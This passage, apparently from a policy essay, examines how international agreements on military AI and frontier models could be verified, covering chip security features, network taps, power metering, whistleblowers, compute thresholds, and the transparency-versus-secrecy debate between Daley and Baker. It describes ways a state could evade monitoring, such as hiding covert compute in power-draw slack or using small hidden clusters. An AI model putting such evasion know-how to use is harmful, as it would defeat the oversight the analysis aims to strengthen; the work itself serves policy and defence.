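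The enemy could also look at the total number of alarms. An army that never broke the rule would cause about 200 false alarms in 10,000 strikes, and chance would almost never raise that to 288. With 288 alarms, the enemy could be fairly sure that some strikes had broken the rule, but it wouldn't know which ones. It would also need to know the test's error rate very precisely. If the test flagged 2.9 percent of lawful strikes instead of 2 percent, even an army that obeyed the rule would cause about 290 alarms. A new type of drone or jammer could easily change the rate by that much.

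An army that retaliated only when alarms stayed above the expected rate would protect the rule from isolated mistakes, much as British and German officers did when they treated gas incidents as accidents. But its opponent could then break the rule occasionally without facing retaliation.

### Whether restraint needs inspectors

Some rules have lasted without formal checks. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and on blinding lasers. Supporters of a similar norm for autonomous weapons can add that armies have their own reasons to keep people in control, such as the risk of attacking their own troops, and that an army following the norm for such reasons does not need to know whether its enemy follows it too.

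Scharre and Lamberth argue that when each side's restraint depends on the other's, both need some way to observe what the other does, even without formal verification. A surgeon can find an expanding bullet, but an autonomous attack may leave no comparable evidence that the weapon acted on its own.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system. States have violated it, including the Soviet Union, which ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. The right to inspect is not enough either, since members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand "challenge inspections" of one another but have never carried one out.

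Fujimoto and Benz blame the lack of biological weapons inspections partly on the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the technology having both peaceful and military uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to inspect, because software is intangible and changes quickly. They want AI researchers and arms control specialists to work out which model weights, code, training data and logs states could share for inspection while protecting their secrets. They concede that getting all the leading military powers to be more open now seems an "insurmountable hurdle", and cite the end of New START as evidence.

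Simmons-Edler and colleagues want special oversight of any weapon that needs modern AI to work and uses it in targeting, whether or not a person supervises it. This would avoid some of the dispute over who chose a target, because a drone that can switch between human and autonomous control would be covered whichever mode was on. Instead of a fixed treaty, they propose a voluntary group of states that would agree on testing standards, with each government testing its own weapons. Those tests could show whether a weapon trained on forest scenes misidentifies vehicles in a desert. But an enemy would have to trust the government's own results, and could not learn from them whether a person had approved a particular attack.

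Governments could begin with smaller measures that need no treaty. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) recommends crisis hotlines and sharing information about incidents. Altmann thinks sealed records could also be introduced this way. An army would give the hashes of its records to a trusted intermediary, which could confirm that a record was authentic if the army later chose to release it. But in a voluntary scheme, an army could leave out attacks it did not want examined.

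## Checking AI models and cyber tools: what monitoring of computing hardware can show

A sealed record might show who ordered a drone strike, but not whether someone is building a dangerous AI model. Most proposals for checking limits on models would instead monitor compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. A large AI project also needs data, algorithms, skilled staff and electricity, but these are harder to monitor. Data and algorithms take up little space, staff may work on other projects, and electricity has many other uses. High-end AI chips are much more specialised, and a large project needs thousands of them, housed in buildings with large power supplies and cooling systems.

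*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and that three firms make the fast memory AI chips require. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore record new chips and track each one to a data centre.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, but its catalogue of large data centres, which relies on public sources, covers only 15 percent of the chips. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is distinctive. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if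 dangerous models come to need less compute, inspectors will lose the ability to find hidden chips before they lose the ability to monitor known ones.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that a government could use without the suspect country's permission: studying satellite images, energy use, customs records and large payments, and encouraging insiders to come forward. A determined state could evade any one of these, for instance by building underground or buying through shell companies, but evading all five at once would be harder.

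### Six layers of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, sets out a detailed scheme for inspecting AI projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Companies and governments would declare their large clusters of chips and what they ran on them. Inspectors would check that the declared work had taken place and that it followed the rules. They would also look for undeclared work on known clusters, and for secret clusters. All four checks would need to be strong, because a cheat would choose whichever was easiest to evade.

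The scheme has six layers, each of which could in principle perform all four checks.

**Security features in the chips.** Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, stating which model and data the chip had used. A related feature, Confidential Computing, would let an inspector test a model without seeing its contents. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a new licence, which would make hidden chips useless. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried private safety tests with Anthropic. But a state that controls the chips has time and physical access to attack these features. Individual researchers with small budgets have already broken the protections of leading companies. It may be impossible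 to repair flaws once a chip has left the factory, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

**Network taps.** Separate devices could sample the data passing between chips, and analysts could check whether it matched the declared work. Both sides could examine the devices for hidden functions, and technicians could add some versions to existing data centres. The volume of data is a problem, because a fast link between servers could fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds. Tapping the links between individual chips would reveal more, but manufacturers would have to redesign the equipment to allow it. An operator might also encrypt the data or send it by another route. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a design for a tapping device, but the problem of undeclared computers is outside its scope.

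Inspectors could check for hidden work by re-running random parts of the declared work on computers they trust, using the results to estimate how much energy all the declared work should have needed, and comparing that estimate with the data centre's power meter readings. But the same number of operations can take different amounts of energy. If a declared job could take anywhere from 100 to 140 units, an operator who completes it with 100 can use the other 40 for hidden work without the meter showing anything unusual.

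Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this gap on Nvidia's A100 chips. Even with a perfect power meter, an operator could hide work equal to at least 41 percent of what the machine could have done in the declared number format. The theoretical upper limit was 116 percent. It exceeds 100 percent because hidden work can use a faster number format, but it combines worst cases that might never occur together. The strictest additional checks lowered this limit to about 6 percent.

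**Whistleblower programmes.** Many people might notice a large violation, since OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Inspectors could ask employees whether the company's declarations matched what they knew. If employees made regular visits of equal length to an office guarded by the inspectors, their employer would find it harder to identify who had reported something. Financial regulators already depend on whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues cite three who received $83 million after their information about the bank Merrill Lynch led to a $415 million settlement. A state could respond by confining a secret project to a small, loyal team, and the team will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

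**Interviews.** Inspectors could also question employees who did not intend to report anything, and look for contradictions between their accounts. This would fail if the employees could lie convincingly. Baker and his colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

**National intelligence.** Governments can use spies, intercepted messages and hacking without permission from the country they suspect. Nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. However, other governments may not believe the evidence, and an agency that hacks into a foreign laboratory to check compliance with a limit on cyber tools is using such a tool itself.

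| Layer | How ready it is | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Versions exist, but are probably not secure enough | Better designs, adopted in leading chips, and perhaps the replacement of old ones |
| Network taps | Not ready | Suitable devices and a way to reconstruct the work from samples |
| Power meters and other sensors | Not ready as a complete system | Better estimates of energy use, secure meters and trusted computers |
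| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to set up | Evidence that they work against a determined state |
| Interviews | Possible at short notice | Evidence that trained employees cannot deceive inspectors |
| National intelligence | In use already | A way to convince governments that cannot see the sources |

Baker and his colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident in such a system, but that someone could probably get round the technical layers until research improves them. They call the six layers "largely independent", which seems optimistic for those that rely on people. A government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens whistleblowing and interviews, and makes it harder for foreign agencies to recruit informants. The layers can also support one another, since tampering with thousands of chips would require staff who might talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International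 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand highly capable AI adversaries.

### 29,000 chips to train a model, eight to run it

The following calculation shows what these layers can and cannot detect. A 2023 American executive order, since withdrawn, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) estimates the compute a customer has used by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve, and the time they run. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

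- In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations.
- A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days therefore needs about 29,000 chips.
- With 5,000 chips, the same run would take about 580 days.
- With a single server of eight chips, it would take about 990 years.

At the ratio of power to chips that Koopmanschap and Barten use for satellites, 29,000 chips need about 29 megawatts, nearly three times the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. The site with 5,000 chips might escape notice, but the project would take almost six times as long. Once training is finished, a single server of eight chips may be enough to run the model. It would need about eight kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric kettles. Even under the strictest limit that Kimpson and colleagues calculated, the operator of a 29,000-chip cluster could hide work equal to the output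 of about 1,700 chips.

Building a capability may therefore be observable even when using it is not. Evidence about chips is of some help in checking a rule on first deployment, because other governments can learn from a large training run that a new model may soon be ready. Inspectors would then need to know whether the developer had given anyone access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that chip security features or network taps might show that every copy of a model remained encrypted and could run only on monitored chips. A commercial release to millions of customers would require many chips and be easy to notice even without such technology, but giving the model to one intelligence unit with one server would be much harder to detect.

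Monitoring chips provides almost no evidence about first use. An AI agent that opens the breakers in a foreign power grid may need less computing than an ordinary company's customer service, and the server's power consumption would not show which job it was doing. Evidence of use has to come from the victim's network or from records kept by whoever ran the model.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. If better methods made training ten times as efficient, 2,900 chips could produce the same model in 100 days. Daley notes that a model can gain abilities without another training run by using more computation on each answer. Some military models are small. A programme that recognises tanks for a drone, for example, could stay far below any threshold designed for general-purpose AI.

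*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a developer might also cheat by doing forbidden research on a small hidden cluster, then using the results to train a model on a large declared one. Inspectors monitoring the declared cluster could search the training run for unfamiliar methods. This might expose the hidden research, but only if the developer needed the larger cluster.

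### Why nobody can count a stockpile of software flaws

Cyber tools often depend on software flaws that the manufacturer does not know about. Intelligence agencies collect such flaws for spying and sabotage. A description of a flaw may fit in a short file, so inspectors have nothing like a missile silo to photograph. Even a government that handed over its complete list could not prove that it had kept nothing back.

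Showing an inspector the flaw would also make it much less useful. A missile still works after an inspector has counted it, but a rival that learns of a flaw can protect its own computers or use the flaw itself. If the manufacturer finds out, it can issue a fix, and the flaw gradually stops working as people install the fix, which may take a long time. NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed more than three months earlier.

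*ExTRUST* (2023) proposes a way for governments to reduce their stockpiles of security flaws without revealing them. Each government would enter coded descriptions of its flaws into a cryptographic system that identifies only those held by more than one government. Suppose one state holds 60 flaws, another holds 40, and ten appear on both lists. The system would reveal the ten matches and keep the other 80 flaws secret. The two governments could then report the matches to the manufacturers. They might accept this because a flaw that a rival also knows is less useful as a weapon and more dangerous to leave unrepaired.

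This would make everyone's computers safer, but it would not verify a limit on stockpiles, because either state could leave out its most valuable flaws without being detected. The descriptions also have to be precise enough to distinguish similar flaws, yet general enough for two teams to describe the same flaw in the same way. Advanced AI makes the size of a stockpile less important, because a model at OpenAI's Critical level could search for new flaws after a government had given up its old ones. Defenders with a similar model could find and repair some of the new flaws first.

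Another approach is to investigate attacks after they happen. In 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, proposed an independent organisation that would investigate cyberattacks by states and publish the evidence. Like the UN team that collected samples at Ghouta, its investigators could start with evidence from the victim. They would still find it hard to establish who was responsible, and they could not show whether a government possessed a tool it had never used.

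Companies that supply AI models through the cloud could help by keeping logs of customers' prompts and the models' responses. If investigators found an unusual program on a hospital's computers, they could ask these companies whether a customer had used a model to write it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storing these logs would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of running a large model. Privacy is a greater obstacle, since the logs might contain medical records or state secrets. Some companies already let customers choose to have nothing stored. Providers could keep only a random sample, delete records after a few days, or let large customers store their own. But Volt Typhoon's hackers stayed in some American networks for years, so records of how such an intrusion began might no longer exist by the time anyone discovered it.

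Billing records would reveal less about individual customers and might last longer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes audits in which cloud providers would report each customer's total compute use twice a year. A sudden increase might suggest that a customer was training a model, but the total would not show whether a smaller customer was repairing its own network or attacking someone else's.

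### What happens when others have the model

Developers store a trained model's numbers, called its weights, in files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers let anyone download their weights, while others keep them secret, though thieves may steal them. Both publication and theft change the evidence available to inspectors.

| Method | What it might show | After others obtain the weights |
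|---|---|---|
| Monitoring chips | Someone is training a large new model | They can run the model, or adapt it, without a large training run |
| Comparing stockpiles | Two states hold the same flaw | People outside the scheme can use the model to find flaws |
| Investigating an attack | How the intruder got in, and perhaps which model helped | Identifying the model no longer narrows the suspects to its developer and customers |
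| Keeping logs | What customers asked the model to do | The developer has no record of what others do with their copies |

Publishing a model's weights is the easiest kind of first deployment to verify, because anyone can see it and check the date. It is also almost impossible to reverse, since the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. If a government's model is stolen, the thief could use it against a rival of that government, and the rival might reasonably but wrongly suspect the government of breaking its promise never to use the model first.

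These possibilities make the timing of inspections important. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants monitoring to continue during training and a quick way to challenge suspicious runs. Baker and his colleagues accept that no agreement could permanently prevent others from acquiring a given capability, because chips and training methods keep improving. They think monitoring could give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before similar ones spread.

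### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley examines the politics of such monitoring by imagining an agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare its large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. Neither would have to stop training, but each would get some warning of what the other was building.

To confirm that a run stayed within its declared size, a monitor might ask how many chips a site had, how they were connected and how busy they were. The monitor could also infer from the answers how quickly the country could gather computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did military work. This trade-off between transparency and security is familiar, but Daley argues that AI makes it worse over time.

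Better monitoring technology can leave the two governments further from an agreement. Software that can detect an undeclared run can also combine inspection data with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when a rival's next model will be ready. A government also has to consider what future AI might learn from records it hands over today. Both possibilities give governments more reason to restrict access, which reinforces the cycle of secrecy, doubt and demands for access that Daley describes. Politicians who oppose the agreement can also reinforce this cycle by presenting each remaining way to cheat as proof that verification is impossible, as opponents of a nuclear test ban did.

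Daley's main remedy is "filterability", or separating the evidence of compliance from the secrets around it. The inspected country should be able to check what the monitoring system has collected, kept and passed on, because a promise by inspectors to ignore what they should not see would not be enough.

In one possible design, proposed by Baker and his colleagues, inspectors would supply and guard trusted computers that tested a country's models and data. The country would guard the surrounding room and control what left it, so the inspectors might take away only a "yes" or "no" on whether a model complied. But a system that reported daily whether a country's computing had passed a certain level would show a rival when each large training run began. A single year-end report would reveal far less but come too late to be a warning.

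Daley therefore wants researchers to test what repeated answers reveal, especially when combined with other information. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but he says whether this would work against a state is still conjecture. A treaty also could not limit what intelligence agencies learned from other sources.

Daley's second proposal is that governments and independent experts test methods of evasion together before negotiations begin. They would agree beforehand on what a cheater could do, have other teams repeat the tests, and publish how much uncertainty remained, leaving out any instructions for cheating. Opponents could still call the remaining risk unacceptable, but they would find it harder to raise a new technical objection whenever agreement seemed close. Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle of suspicion, but he does not expect them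 to end it.

He assumes that both governments want a warning more than they want secrecy. If a short lead in AI could become a permanent advantage, the leading country would have little reason to accept any monitoring. The cycle should also be weaker where outsiders need little access. Checking a limit on the number of very large data centres, for instance, would rely more on satellites and less on knowing what each chip was doing, but it would also reveal less about whether anyone was building a dangerous model.

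Baker was more hopeful in 2023, when he compared monitoring large training runs with nuclear arms control. He argued that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those some nuclear agreement had already overcome. Governments might hesitate to reveal where their data centres were, but the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. His rough calculations suggested that direct inspections would cost about as much as inspections under the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, or less.

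Baker also found that strong inspection systems had grown out of weaker ones. Nuclear inspectors began with research reactors, long before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. He therefore recommended starting with a limited system for AI that governments could expand quickly after a crisis. He also recommended developing secure, affordable ways to inspect chips while protecting secrets.

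Daley and Baker disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Baker's optimism depends on whether inspectors can protect secrets, and Daley doubts that they can. Baker's later work shows that much preparation remains. In 2025 he and his colleagues judged the security of current chips to be weak, and in 2026 he, Kimpson and Graham published measurements showing that power meters alone would miss a great deal.

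The nuclear comparison also has limits that preparation would not remove. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that neither could gain a decisive advantage, which may not be true of AI. Baker's comparison covers training models on large numbers of chips, which inspectors can count much as they count missiles. It is less helpful once training has finished, because a country can delete a model in front of inspectors and still have a copy, which is not possible with a warhead.
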